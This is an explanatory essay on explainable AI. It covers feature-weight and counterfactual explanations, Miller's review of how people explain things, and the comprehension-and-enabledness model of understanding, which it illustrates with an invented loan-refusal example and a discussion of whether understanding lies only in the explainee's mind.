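# Cognitive and socio-technical models of understanding in explainable AI

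## What AI explanations are for and why understanding is disputed

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods to make the outputs and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. The idea goes back about half a century to expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules their makers had written. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe today's work as a second wave that followed the spread of machine learning. An expert system could display the rules it had applied, but a neural network computes its answer from millions of numerical values acquired in training, and showing someone all of them would explain very little.

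Developers can get round this by using a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, or by keeping the opaque model and adding a separate technique that explains its output afterwards, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. Opaque models often predict better, though Liao and Varshney point out that readable ones can match them on well-structured data with meaningful features. Large language models have no readable alternative, which is why Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regard post-hoc methods as often the only tools available.

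People may not understand a model even when its workings are fully disclosed. Liao and Varshney therefore treat explainability as dependent on the person receiving the explanation, because what helps varies with what that person already knows and wants to do.

### Who asks for explanations

People want explanations of the same system for different reasons. *GFGE* (2026), a paper proposing a common framework for XAI methods, gives typical examples. A developer may want to inspect the data or the structure of the model. A professional who works with the system, such as a doctor, may want to check a prediction against knowledge of the field. Someone subject to a decision may ask why it was made and what could change it. Liao and Varshney add managers, who must decide whether to adopt a system, and regulators, who audit it for fairness or safety.

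These roles are only a rough guide, because one person's needs change with the situation. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor using a program that assesses patients' risk. The doctor wants an overview of the program while learning it, and later, when treating a patient, wants the reasoning behind that patient's score. In earlier work, Liao and other collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 applications and collected more than fifty questions that users ask. Many were about the training data, the system's accuracy or how to use its output properly, and explaining the model's inner workings would not answer them.

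In practice, explanations have served the people who build AI systems better than the people affected by them. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an XAI method. Twenty named understanding patterns in data as a goal, 20 named enhancing trust, and 18 named debugging. Only three mentioned regulatory compliance. Fifteen reported difficulty explaining results to end users. The sample is small, and the true share with difficulties could well be higher, because people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

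### Feature weights and counterfactuals

XAI research has shifted towards the insides of neural networks, but practitioners still mostly use feature weights. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 of the 34 respondents had used them. A feature is one piece of the information that goes into a model, such as a symptom, a word or an income. A feature-weight explanation lists the features that most affected a decision and shows the direction of each one's effect.

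*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method for producing such a list. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME shows that sneezing and headache count towards the prediction while the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare this with medical knowledge and decide whether to rely on the prediction.

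LIME obtains the weights by experiment, without looking inside the model. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some features removed at random, and runs the original model on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies that stay close to the original case. In symbols, for a model f and a case x, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

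L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates f on the altered copies, πₓ is the closeness of each copy to x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. In their experiments Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of features that g could use, so that a person could take in the list. The price is that the list holds only in the neighbourhood of one case. A feature that decides this patient's prediction may hardly matter for the next.

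In a second example from the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but LIME's lists showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Any reader can see that these words are a poor basis for the prediction. Recognizing that a flu prediction rests on the wrong symptom takes medical training, so the usefulness of this kind of list depends on who reads it.

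Counterfactual explanations start from the person who receives them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The explanation is that the applicant would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation gives the values of the variables that led to a result, and other values that would have led to a different result if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the difference between the two sets of values is the smallest that would change the result. Wachter and colleagues concede that the smallest change may be useless if the person cannot make it, and they suggest offering several counterfactuals.

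They had three aims for people subject to automated decisions: to understand why a decision was reached, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time. None of these requires an account of the system's internal logic. A counterfactual also does not show that the decision was sensible. In one of their examples, someone thinks a person is more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. A counterfactual about the star sign would describe that belief correctly, though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

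A list of feature weights would show the refused applicant that income counted heavily against the application, and perhaps that a steady job counted in its favour, but it would give no target income. The counterfactual gives that target but leaves out whatever else the bank weighed. Liao and Varshney accordingly pair feature weights with the question "why?" and counterfactuals with the question of how to get a different result.

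European law now bears on the choice. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, reports that the court held the customer was entitled to an explanation that made it possible to understand and challenge the decision. Providing the algorithm would not be enough, but it might be enough to state how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The standard is therefore the customer's understanding, but the press release gives no test for when a customer has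 understood.

### Miller's review of how people explain

Three terms help describe such a test. The explainer is the person or system that explains, the explainee receives the explanation, and the explanandum is the thing explained. In the loan example, these are the bank's system, the applicant and the refusal.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller complained that XAI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although experts in a model are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

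The review distinguishes three meanings of "explanation". The first is a cognitive process, in which someone works out the causes of an event and selects some of them. The second is the product of that process, the explanation itself. The third is a social process, in which explainer and explainee interact with the aim of giving the explainee enough information to understand the causes. In XAI, LIME's search for influential features corresponds to the cognitive process, and the list of features it produces is the product. LIME does not carry out the social process, such as helping a doctor understand the list.

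Miller drew four findings from the literature:

- People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they do not name the alternative.
- They expect one or two selected causes, never the complete set, and biases affect the selection.
- Causes satisfy them better than probabilities or statistical generalisations do.
- Explaining is social: explainers fit what they offer to their beliefs about what the explainee already believes.

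An invented dialogue in the review illustrates the findings. A program labels a picture of a small animal as a spider, and a user asks why it chose spider instead of beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The user asks how it counted eight, and the program highlights the legs on the image. The user then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and learns that the program classifies only arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. No single list or sentence prepared in advance could have answered all these questions, because each follow-up arose from the previous answer.

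Miller's evidence comes mainly from people explaining things to other people. To apply it to machines, Miller relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect the kind of explanations they expect from humans. This is plausible for a system that converses, but less obvious for a bar chart of feature weights.

XAI researchers could have supplied more direct evidence, but they have seldom looked for it. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers containing keywords about explainability. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues found such studies in 11% of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, while 77% proposed a new method.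 The two figures differ partly because Suh and colleagues found human studies through search terms and will have missed any that used other words, whereas Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about each paper. Neither figure is specific to research on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Still, by either count, most of the field has studied explanations as products and not the social process of explaining.

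### The dispute about understanding

If explanations are meant to produce understanding, XAI needs an account of what understanding is. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023; journal version in *Cognitive Systems Research*, 2025) offers a cognitive model that describes understanding by what an individual explainee knows (comprehension) and knows how to do (enabledness). Its conclusion argues that this is too narrow, since explanations always take place in a social context, and calls for a "broad notion of understanding" that includes context, interaction, group membership and wider socio-technical relations, meaning those between people, institutions and technology. This call can be read in two ways. If understanding is an individual's knowledge and ability, social surroundings can help or hinder it, but a well-made test of the individual can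 establish whether an explanation worked. If the surroundings are part of understanding, such a test misses some of what it should measure. The paper says these aspects "should also be considered" in developing XAI, which is compatible with both readings.

Buschmeier and colleagues imagine a loan client who uses a bank's website with counterfactual explanations. By varying income, loan amount and term, the client discovers that small changes to several of them may work better than a large change to one. The example left Buschmeier and colleagues dissatisfied because they had to assume a client who already knew how to read counterfactuals and explore with them methodically. Without that knowledge, the client might learn little from the website, and the website would not detect this. They prefer a system that builds the explanation jointly with the client, which they call co-construction.

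All twenty authors belong to "Constructing Explainability" (TRR 318), a research centre run by the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld and funded by the German Research Foundation. It began work in July 2021 and has more than 60 researchers from seven disciplines, including computer science, linguistics, psychology and sociology. According to Paderborn University's *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence*, a second phase of three and a half years, with about €14 million, was to start in January 2026 and focus on the context of explanations. TRR 318 announced that one of its new projects examines how users of systems like ChatGPT gradually build understanding through their exchanges with them.

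The paper's closing appeal fits the social view of explaining that the centre has held from the start, so it needs support from elsewhere. In TRR 318's *Toward a More Social Approach to AI Research*, the centre's spokesperson, the psycholinguist Katharina Rohlfing, says that social aspects often drop out of XAI because technology developers find them difficult to grasp. A broader notion of understanding will be of little use to those developers until someone turns it into decisions they can make.

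These decisions have a sensible order, and Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field has mostly reversed it by building methods before deciding what they were for. The designer of the loan website would first specify what an applicant should know and be able to do after reading the explanation. The designer would next decide whether that specification can be limited to the applicant's mind, because this determines how much else the design has to cover. The designer can then describe the situation of use, which might be a phone at home or a desk in a branch with an adviser present, and choose between a fixed text and an exchange that adapts to the applicant. The design also has to allow for differences between the groups applicants belong to and for the bank's power over all of them. Only then is there something definite to test, and the test has to distinguish applicants who understand the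 refusal from those who only feel that they do.

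## Specifying what an explainee should know and be able to do

"The applicant should understand the refusal" is too vague a goal for the designer of a loan website. An applicant who can repeat the bank's reason would meet it, and so would one who can work out which loan the bank would grant. Buschmeier and colleagues' cognitive model distinguishes these two kinds of understanding and treats each as a matter of degree.

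### The four-field model

Comprehension is knowledge that one can put into words, and enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something. Both range from shallow to deep. Shallow comprehension consists of a few isolated facts, while deep comprehension includes many concepts and the relations between them. Someone with shallow enabledness can follow a fixed routine in familiar conditions, while someone with deep enabledness can adapt the skill to new conditions. Combining the two types with the two levels gives four fields.

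The paper's main example is a while-loop, a programming construct that repeats instructions as long as a condition holds. The example program prints the song "99 bottles". It sets a counter to 99, and while the counter is greater than 0, it prints a verse and subtracts 1.

A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the instructions repeat while the counter is above 0. A person with deep comprehension also understands that the loop ends because the instructions inside it lower the number that the condition checks. They may notice that the program will print "1 bottles", and may realise that the same construct could retry a download over a bad connection until the whole file has arrived. Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77 or count down in twos, but fixing "1 bottles" by rearranging lines and combining several loops requires deep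 enabledness.

Buschmeier and colleagues then describe a typical person for each combination:

- Shallow comprehension, shallow enabledness: a novice who can make a loop run exactly three times, but does not know that a condition can also compare two changing values and could not write one that does.
- Shallow comprehension, deep enabledness: a self-taught programmer who gets stopping conditions right from experience, but has no formal training in logic or algorithms.
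- Deep comprehension, shallow enabledness: a programmer who fully grasps the stopping condition but cannot rewrite it in recursive form, as a procedure that calls itself.
- Deep comprehension, deep enabledness: a programmer who knows the theory of such algorithms and writes the right condition without effort in whatever language the job requires.

The paper acknowledges that the four boxes are a simplification. The levels have no sharp boundaries, the two types depend on each other, and what counts as deep varies with the subject and the goal. Knowledge of the loop that is deep for someone who only wants to run the program may be shallow for someone who has to maintain it. A designer who asks for "deep understanding" without a clear goal has therefore specified very little.

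### Its sources in research on learning

The distinction between conceptual and procedural knowledge comes from educational psychology. In *Types and qualities of knowledge* (1996), de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler arranged knowledge in a matrix, with types on one side and qualities on the other. Conceptual knowledge covers facts, concepts and principles, while procedural knowledge covers actions that turn one state into another. Buschmeier and colleagues base comprehension on the first and enabledness on the second. The qualities include level (surface or deep), structure, automation, generality and modality, which is the form the knowledge takes, such as words or pictures. Only level became an axis of the four-field model. Buschmeier and colleagues also discuss the other qualities, and they note that an explanation can leave someone with a false structure at a very deep level. A target therefore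 has to specify correct knowledge as well as a level.

The idea of ascending levels draws heavily on Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 classification of educational objectives. Krathwohl (2002), in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, lists its six categories as knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Bloom's group ordered them from simple to complex and assumed that each built on the ones before it. The later revision turned the categories into verbs (remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate, create) and put kinds of knowledge on a separate dimension. Buschmeier and colleagues treat the progression from remembering to creating as one from shallow to deep, with applying in the middle. They add that the verb alone does not determine the level, since writing a new sentence and writing a new scientific article are both acts of creation. The four-field model treats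 comprehension as a type of understanding with its own shallow and deep levels, whereas Bloom's original scheme made it a single low level.

Research on mathematics learning supports separating the type of knowledge from its depth. Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015) recount in *Not a One-Way Street* that some researchers used to define conceptual knowledge by its quality, as knowledge rich in connections. The field has since largely agreed to define it by type. Under the old definition, a flexible, well-connected skill would have counted as conceptual knowledge, so nobody could have asked whether skills and concepts develop separately.

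The same review exposes a weakness in the four-field model. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues hold that conceptual knowledge can be implicit, meaning that a learner can have it without being able to express it. Buschmeier and colleagues first say that comprehension is always explicit, but later discuss learners who could neither solve a mathematical problem nor explain it in words, though their gestures already contained relevant information. Requiring explainees to put what they understand into words makes sense for an applicant who may have to contest a refusal in writing, but it is too strict as a condition for all comprehension.

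### How each type supports the other

Buschmeier and colleagues call the link between the two types bootstrapping. They take the term from research on language acquisition, where progress at one level of language, such as its sounds, helps a child progress at another, such as grammar. A novice who alters the loop and watches the output learns what the condition does, and learning more about programming languages makes the novice better at altering loops. However, someone who experiments without any theory may form a false idea of how the loop works.

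Experiments with schoolchildren support the claim that conceptual and procedural knowledge improve each other. In *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999) gave fourth- and fifth-graders problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. Some children had a brief lesson on what it means for the two sides to be equal, some had a lesson on a correct procedure for filling the gap, and a control group had no lesson. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues report that children taught the procedure understood the concept better afterwards than the control group did, and that children taught the concept became better at the procedure. In a longer-term study of equation solving, each type of knowledge predicted later gains in the other about equally strongly.

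Practice does not always have this effect. In a study by Canobi, which the review describes, children solved arithmetic problems in nine ten-minute sessions. They improved in both concepts and procedures when the problems were ordered by a conceptual principle, but only slightly in procedures and not at all in concepts when the same problems came in random order. The best order for teaching concepts and procedures is less certain. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found no study that compared teaching concepts first with teaching procedures first. In the closest study, sixth-graders who alternated between conceptual and procedural lessons on decimals learned the concepts as well as those who had all the conceptual lessons first, and learned the procedures better.

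For the loan website, this favours a short statement of the rule followed by trials in a deliberate order, such as lengthening the term while keeping the loan amount and income the same. An applicant who changes figures at random may learn much less. But the evidence comes from children who had lessons and repeated practice in mathematics, whereas a loan applicant may spend two minutes on the page and never return. A designer who needs both types of understanding should therefore aim at both directly, without relying on one to lead to the other.

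### Uneven understanding

Buschmeier and colleagues expect large gaps between comprehension and enabledness to be rare because each helps the other develop. Their best example of deep enabledness with shallow comprehension is a native English speaker who chooses correctly between "I work" and "I am working" but cannot give the rule. Such speakers are very common, so the claim holds only because the paper limits it to complex skills that people acquire through explanations, and native speakers acquire their grammar without any.

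Outside help can also widen the gap. Someone who cannot program may get a script to run by asking a colleague or a chatbot, and may even manage it again in slightly different circumstances. The paper treats choosing flexibly among such resources as a sign of deeper enabledness, but notes that a person needs some grasp of the problem to ask a useful question. Long practice can have a similar effect on experts, because the knowledge behind a skill may become harder to put into words as the skill becomes automatic.

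The opposite gap, in which people know something but fail to use it, is familiar from schools, and psychologists call it inert knowledge. Buschmeier and colleagues describe a person who knows a great deal about spinning wheels, fibres and twist, but cannot spin good yarn because they have never learned how fast to draw out the fibre or how to correct an error. Besides lacking practice, a person may lack the motivation to use the knowledge or may not recognise the situation that calls for it. These causes need different remedies, and teaching more facts addresses none of them. The paper calls this combination of knowledge without ability rare, but also a persistent problem in education. It seems safest for designers to expect it, especially where an explanation only describes a system and gives the explainee no chance to act.

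### Agency

Buschmeier and colleagues focus most on the combination of deep comprehension and deep enabledness, because they link it to agency, the ability to act flexibly towards one's own goals. They collect definitions from several disciplines. One describes digital agency as the ability to control and adapt to a digital world, and another ties agency to deliberate change in line with one's beliefs and goals. Their own account requires at least a medium degree of both comprehension and enabledness. A person shows agency by using existing knowledge to solve an unfamiliar problem, which someone who can only follow a memorised routine cannot do.

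The paper is inconsistent about how closely understanding and agency are linked. It describes deep understanding of both types as a prerequisite for agency, but in one place says that a high degree of both *is* agency. Only the first, weaker claim is plausible, because an applicant may understand a bank's rule perfectly and still have no way of earning more, borrowing less or taking longer to repay.

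### Understanding as a set of abilities

In a rival account, *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) describe understanding in terms of what a person can do with respect to a system, without dividing it into knowing that and knowing how. They argue that a useful concept of understanding for XAI must be supported by research in the disciplines involved, cover the different kinds of understanding that different people need, be measurable, and show how understanding contributes to what society wants from AI, such as fairness or accountability.

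They sort the relevant abilities into six clusters and illustrate them with an AI system that ranks job applicants, including one named April. A hiring manager who knows that the number beside April's name is her rank can *recognise* the output. April can *assess* it if she can judge whether her rejection was appropriate. A job consultant who knows from experience that the system will rank April highly at a certain company can *predict* the output. April can *intervene* if she knows what to add to her application to improve her rank, and a developer can intervene by changing the system itself. The manager can *explain* the output if they can tell April why she was rejected. *Designing* a system means specifying its components and how they work together to meet its requirements, so training a neural network and seeing that it works is not enough.

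Predicting and intervening are easy to confuse, but predicting means reasoning forwards from an application to its result, while intervening means starting from the desired result and looking for an application that would produce it. Speith and colleagues draw the clusters as a pyramid because designing usually demands more than recognising, but people can have a higher ability without a lower one. For example, someone may be able to explain how the ranking is produced but know too little about the job to assess whether the ranking is sensible.

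The four-field model does well on the first two of the four criteria because it draws on several disciplines and can describe many states of understanding. Measurement is harder because, as Buschmeier and colleagues concede, comprehension can be observed only through abilities. The model is also less specific about social goals and builds in only agency. Its advantage is that it can distinguish between two people who perform the same task equally well, one from connected knowledge and the other from routine, and can describe how each might progress. The two accounts are compatible, and a designer can use the four fields to think about what applicants need and the six abilities to write it down.

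Speith and colleagues address the objection that abilities are only a consequence of understanding. Someone might understand a decision but lack the language to explain it, while someone else might recite an explanation without grasping it or predict correctly by luck. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the related point that a person can replicate a process without understanding what lies behind it. Speith and colleagues reply that reciting an explanation or guessing correctly does not count as explaining or predicting, and that asking the person to rephrase the explanation or handle a new case will reveal the difference. They leave open whether abilities are the essence of understanding and claim only that XAI can work with abilities.

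Recent philosophy suggests why it is enough for a designer to define the target in terms of abilities. According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), people use the concept of understanding as an efficient proxy for robust competence, which helps them identify whom to trust and whom to learn from. If so, a target defined by abilities aims at what makes understanding valuable. Requiring robust competence also excludes people who have only memorized answers or guessed correctly, because their success would not carry over to unfamiliar cases.

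The philosopher Krishnan would go further and drop the concept of understanding, so that XAI researchers could work directly on goals such as fairness. Speith and colleagues answer that the same gaps in understanding hinder many different goals, and that researchers need a separate account of understanding to say what an explanation contributes to each. In the loan case, fairness depends on both the bank's rule and the applicant's knowledge of it, and a better explanation can improve only the applicant's knowledge.

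### A refused loan

An invented example makes the choices concrete. A bank approves a loan if the monthly instalment is at most 20% of the applicant's net monthly income. There is no interest, so the rule is

loan ÷ months ≤ 0.2 × income

An applicant who earns 2,000 a month asks to borrow 12,000 over 24 months. The bank refuses because the instalment would be 500 a month, or 25% of income, and the most it would accept at that income is 400. It would approve the application if the income were 2,500, the loan 9,600 or the term 30 months, with everything else unchanged. The applicant could also ask for 10,800 over 27 months, which means borrowing 10% less and taking 12.5% longer to repay. Changing only the loan would require a 20% cut, and changing only the term would require a 25% extension.

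The four combinations of comprehension and enabledness would look like this:

| Comprehension and enabledness | What the applicant can state | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Both shallow | The instalment was too high for the income. | Follow one ready-made suggestion, such as a term of 30 months. |
| Shallow comprehension, deep enabledness | Smaller loans and longer terms help. | Use the bank's online calculator to find a loan that passes, including mixed changes such as 10,800 over 27 months, and do so again for other incomes. |
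| Deep comprehension, shallow enabledness | The 20% rule, and why a longer term can make up for a larger loan. | Follow a ready-made suggestion, but not turn the rule into a new application. |
| Both deep | The rule, its consequences and what it ignores, such as rent or other debts. | Work out new options, choose among them by personal priorities, and adjust the choice when circumstances change. |

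The best option depends on the applicant. Someone who borrows 9,600 must find the other 2,400 elsewhere, and someone who repays over 30 months makes repayments for six months longer. An applicant in the last row can weigh these drawbacks. If their income fell to 1,800, the limit would drop to 360 a month, and they could work out that a loan of 12,000 would then need at least 34 months.

The two middle rows look slightly artificial because the rule is so simple. Anyone who can state it and divide one number by another needs little more to apply it, which is consistent with the view that uneven combinations are rare. But a real credit model may combine hundreds of features. In that case, perhaps nobody at the bank can state its rule, and an applicant who experiments with the website may learn which applications pass without finding out why. A good interactive explanation could then usually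 produce deep enabledness with shallow comprehension.

### Writing the target

*Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (2026) recommends taxonomies like Bloom's for defining what an explanation should teach. Krathwohl splits a learning objective into a verb for the cognitive process and a noun phrase for the knowledge, as in "remember" and "the law of supply and demand". On the loan website, "recall the 20% rule" and "apply the 20% rule to a new loan" involve the same knowledge, but the second requires a different explanation, probably with some practice.

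The pattern leaves out who is learning and why. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) include both in *In Terms of Explainability*, where they define an explanation, for engineers, as information that contributes to a target-group representative's understanding of an explanandum, in a given context and with a given goal. The representative stands for the group's typical background knowledge and ability to process information. Their version of the abilities-based account is too generous, because they hold that a person understands the explanandum if and only if the person has at least one of the relevant abilities. By that condition, an applicant who only recognises the word "refused" understands the refusal, so the target has to specify which ability it requires.

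A complete target for the invented bank might be: "An applicant with no knowledge of banking, reading the refusal at home, can find two changes to the application that would bring approval, in order to decide whether to apply again." This target requires enabledness or, in the terms of Speith and colleagues, the ability to intervene. An applicant who suspects a mistake needs a different target: "The applicant can judge whether the bank applied its rule correctly to the right figures, in order to decide whether to object." This requires assessing, so the explanation would have to show the income figure the bank used and the instalment it calculated. A list of loans that the bank would approve would be of little use to this applicant.

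A later version of the definition by Leue and colleagues also requires the information to be provably correct and to contribute measurably to understanding. Correctness can be proved for the invented rule but not for approximations like LIME's, so a target for such an explanation should specify how far the applicant may rely on it.

Some experimental evidence also supports specifying comprehension and enabledness separately. In *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), trained student assistants explained the board game Quarto! to other students, with no game on the table. One group heard mostly about the pieces and rules, another mostly about strategy, and a third heard explanations that connected the two. The researchers scored 104 participants on both types of understanding. Comprehension did not differ between the groups, but enabledness was higher in the group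 that heard connected explanations than in the other two groups taken together. A designer who targeted only comprehension would have concluded that connecting rules and strategy made no difference.

The finding is fragile. The difference in enabledness was small, the six questions that measured it had low internal consistency (a reliability of .49), and a comparison of all three groups was not statistically significant. The main effect also loses significance if the analysis includes two participants whom the researchers removed for inattentive answers. Four of the six authors helped write the four-field model, so a replication by others would be welcome. The study gives a reason to specify both types, but only weak support for any particular way of doing so.

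### When a shallow target is enough

Buschmeier and colleagues advise against aiming for deep understanding of both types as a rule, even though agency depends on it. People often want a single fact or action, and a long explanation can annoy them. Speith and colleagues agree that an explanation should not always aim for the top of their pyramid and should provide whatever ability the purpose requires. For example, a hiring manager who only has to read a ranking needs to recognise what the numbers mean, while one who has to answer for the decisions needs to know how the system uses the applicants' information.

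Leue and colleagues describe a traffic system with a similar range of users. A passenger in an autonomous car just needs to know that the route changed because of roadworks. The driver of an emergency vehicle wants to cross a junction quickly and safely, so the system supplies a route, along with live pictures so the driver can check it. Even this driver only has to assess one route, and explaining how the system plans routes would waste valuable time.

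Limited attention is another reason for modest aims. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* says that people often ignore AI explanations, much as they skip privacy policies, and recommends that designers first find out about people's motivation, prior knowledge and time constraints. Buschmeier and colleagues divide motivation into whether people expect to succeed in understanding and how much they value understanding. An applicant who has always found banking confusing may give up on a long text at once, even with a lot of money at stake, so one usable suggestion may help them more than a full account of the rule.

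A shallow target is risky when the explainee's circumstances are likely to change, when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when the explainee may need to challenge the decision. Many loan applicants meet at least one of these conditions. The invented bank could reasonably compromise by giving the rule and one option that satisfies it at the top of the page, with a calculator below for applicants who want to explore further. The designer then has a shallow target for everyone and a deeper one for those who choose it, and should evaluate the calculator only on applicants who wanted to use it.

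### Signs of a wrong target

When an explanation doesn't help, the problem may be the explanation or its target. In Speith and colleagues' model, explanations produce understanding, which helps to satisfy a goal. If applicants have not acquired the target ability, the designer should improve the explanation. If they have acquired it and still cannot achieve their goal, the target is probably wrong, unless something else prevents them, such as the bank not offering terms longer than 24 months.

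A target that is too shallow tends to become apparent when the situation changes. Suppose the website tells the applicant only that a loan of 9,600 would be approved. The applicant applies for 9,600 but chooses to repay it in 20 months to clear the debt sooner. The instalment is now 480, or 24% of income, and the bank refuses again. Making the same text clearer would not help, because the applicant remembered and followed the explanation correctly. The applicant did not know that the figure of 9,600 depended on the term.

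If the target is too deep, applicants may leave the page early, or read all of it and then phone the bank to ask how much they can borrow. If it is the wrong type, applicants who can recite the 20% rule ask which loan to choose, and those with a list of passing loans ask why the limit is 20%. Prediction is a popular measure in XAI research, partly because it is easier to test than knowledge of a system's structure. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), for example, likens enabledness to functional understanding, the kind that lets people operate a system, and tests how well they predict a model's behaviour. But being able to predict the next refusal is little help to an applicant who wants to object to a refusal they have already received.

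Some wrong targets produce no complaints. Suppose the applicant earns 2,500 but the bank has recorded 2,000 by mistake, and so has refused a request for 12,000 that it should have approved. If the explanation is designed only to help the applicant find a loan the bank will accept, it suggests 9,600, the applicant agrees, and the bank approves. The explanation has met its target, but the applicant has borrowed 2,400 less than the rule allowed. If the target had been to help the applicant assess the refusal, the page would have shown the recorded income, and the applicant could have corrected it.

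## Deciding whether understanding lies only in the explainee's mind

The targets for the loan website all describe what one applicant knows and can do. Buschmeier and colleagues, who call for a broader notion of understanding, reject a model in which comprehension and enabledness are "discrete processes occurring in the minds of explainees". Whether the designer has to rewrite the targets depends on what exactly they reject.

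### What "discrete" could mean

They might mean that comprehension and enabledness are not separate, or that understanding does not come in separate steps. Neither would add anything to the four-field model, in which comprehension and enabledness already grow together and the transitions between shallow and deep understanding are gradual. Buschmeier and colleagues also cite research on language production to argue that comprehension and enabledness share representations in the brain.

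The remaining possibility is that understanding is not separate from its surroundings. This is still ambiguous, because one thing can depend on another without including it, as a plant depends on rain. The four-field model already allows for a good deal of dependence. An explainee may follow an explanation because of their relationship with the explainer, and can turn to a colleague or a chatbot for help. If the closing argument changes the model, rather than just adding influences to it, it has to mean that understanding includes some of its surroundings.

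The word "processes" is also misleading. In most of the paper, comprehension and enabledness are the knowledge a person has after an explanation, which is a result rather than a process. Explaining can be a joint process even if its result is not joint. For example, two walkers may work out a route together, and afterwards each of them knows the way. Much of the evidence for the broader notion is about how people come to understand something, and it does not settle whether the resulting understanding lies only in the explainee's mind.

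### Four claims in the closing argument

Buschmeier and colleagues make at least four different claims in these last pages, without separating them.

| Claim | Content | Basis in the closing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Social factors change what people understand. | The way a society thinks about a technology affects how individuals understand it, and a social dimension "inevitably informs cognitive processes". |
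| Evidential | Observers need social information to find out what people understand. | Nobody can explain why people adopt or refuse a technology while ignoring social meanings and interactions. |
| Constitutive | Social factors are part of understanding. | A notion of understanding should go beyond processes in individual minds, and one without context is insufficient. |
| Normative | Designers ought to consider social factors for reasons of justice. | Explainers should take account of inequalities between groups and of unequal access to resources, so that XAI does justice to the people it should empower. |

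The normative claim draws on Ehsan and Riedl's call to include people whom a technology excludes, and the causal claim draws on Kronberger's remark that group membership determines what is relevant to people.

None of these claims implies the others. Noise in a bank branch may stop an applicant from following an explanation without being part of what the applicant fails to understand. A bank ought to explain a refusal in a language the applicant can read, even if all understanding takes place in the head. The constitutive claim has the weakest basis in the text. A concept of understanding that leaves out context could be insufficient for building good XAI systems simply because context has such strong effects, which would support only the causal claim. The passage's heading, "Influences brought by society", also suggests causes rather than parts. The constitutive claim therefore needs arguments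 from elsewhere, and several older traditions in anthropology, cognitive science and philosophy provide them.

### Circumstances and the work of interpretation

In the 1980s, many cognitive scientists explained purposeful action as the execution of a plan, a set of instructions in the head that resembled a computer program. In the 1985 Xerox report *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman argued that a plan is more like a map. A map can leave out most detail because travellers can see the terrain, but they have to work out how the two correspond. Suchman used the term "situated action" to stress that how an action unfolds depends essentially on its circumstances. A counterfactual explanation is like a map in this respect, because applicants told that "an income of 2,500 would have brought approval" can use this only once they have connected it with their own job and household.

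People can interpret answers as meaningful even when the answers are random. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a student counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students still found consistent advice in the answers. When one answer contradicted another, they supposed that the counsellor had changed his mind after learning more or had some deeper purpose.

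The experiment supports the causal claim, because the students' beliefs about counsellors must have shaped how they interpreted the answers. They probably would not have found the same advice in coin tosses. But the experiment poses a problem for the view that understanding lies in the interaction itself. The exchange went smoothly and the students came away with advice, yet they understood nothing about the counsellor's views, because the answers did not express any. An applicant could likewise find a sensible rationale in an explanation unrelated to the bank's decision.

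Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defended the older approach against Suchman, Lave and others. They used models called physical symbol systems, which turn sensory information into internal symbols, process them and act on the world. Such a system can take in new information after every step, with or without a long-term plan. Cognitive models therefore have to describe how action depends on circumstances, but this dependence is no reason to give them up. They also saw no conflict between studying how people use computers and studying how people think.

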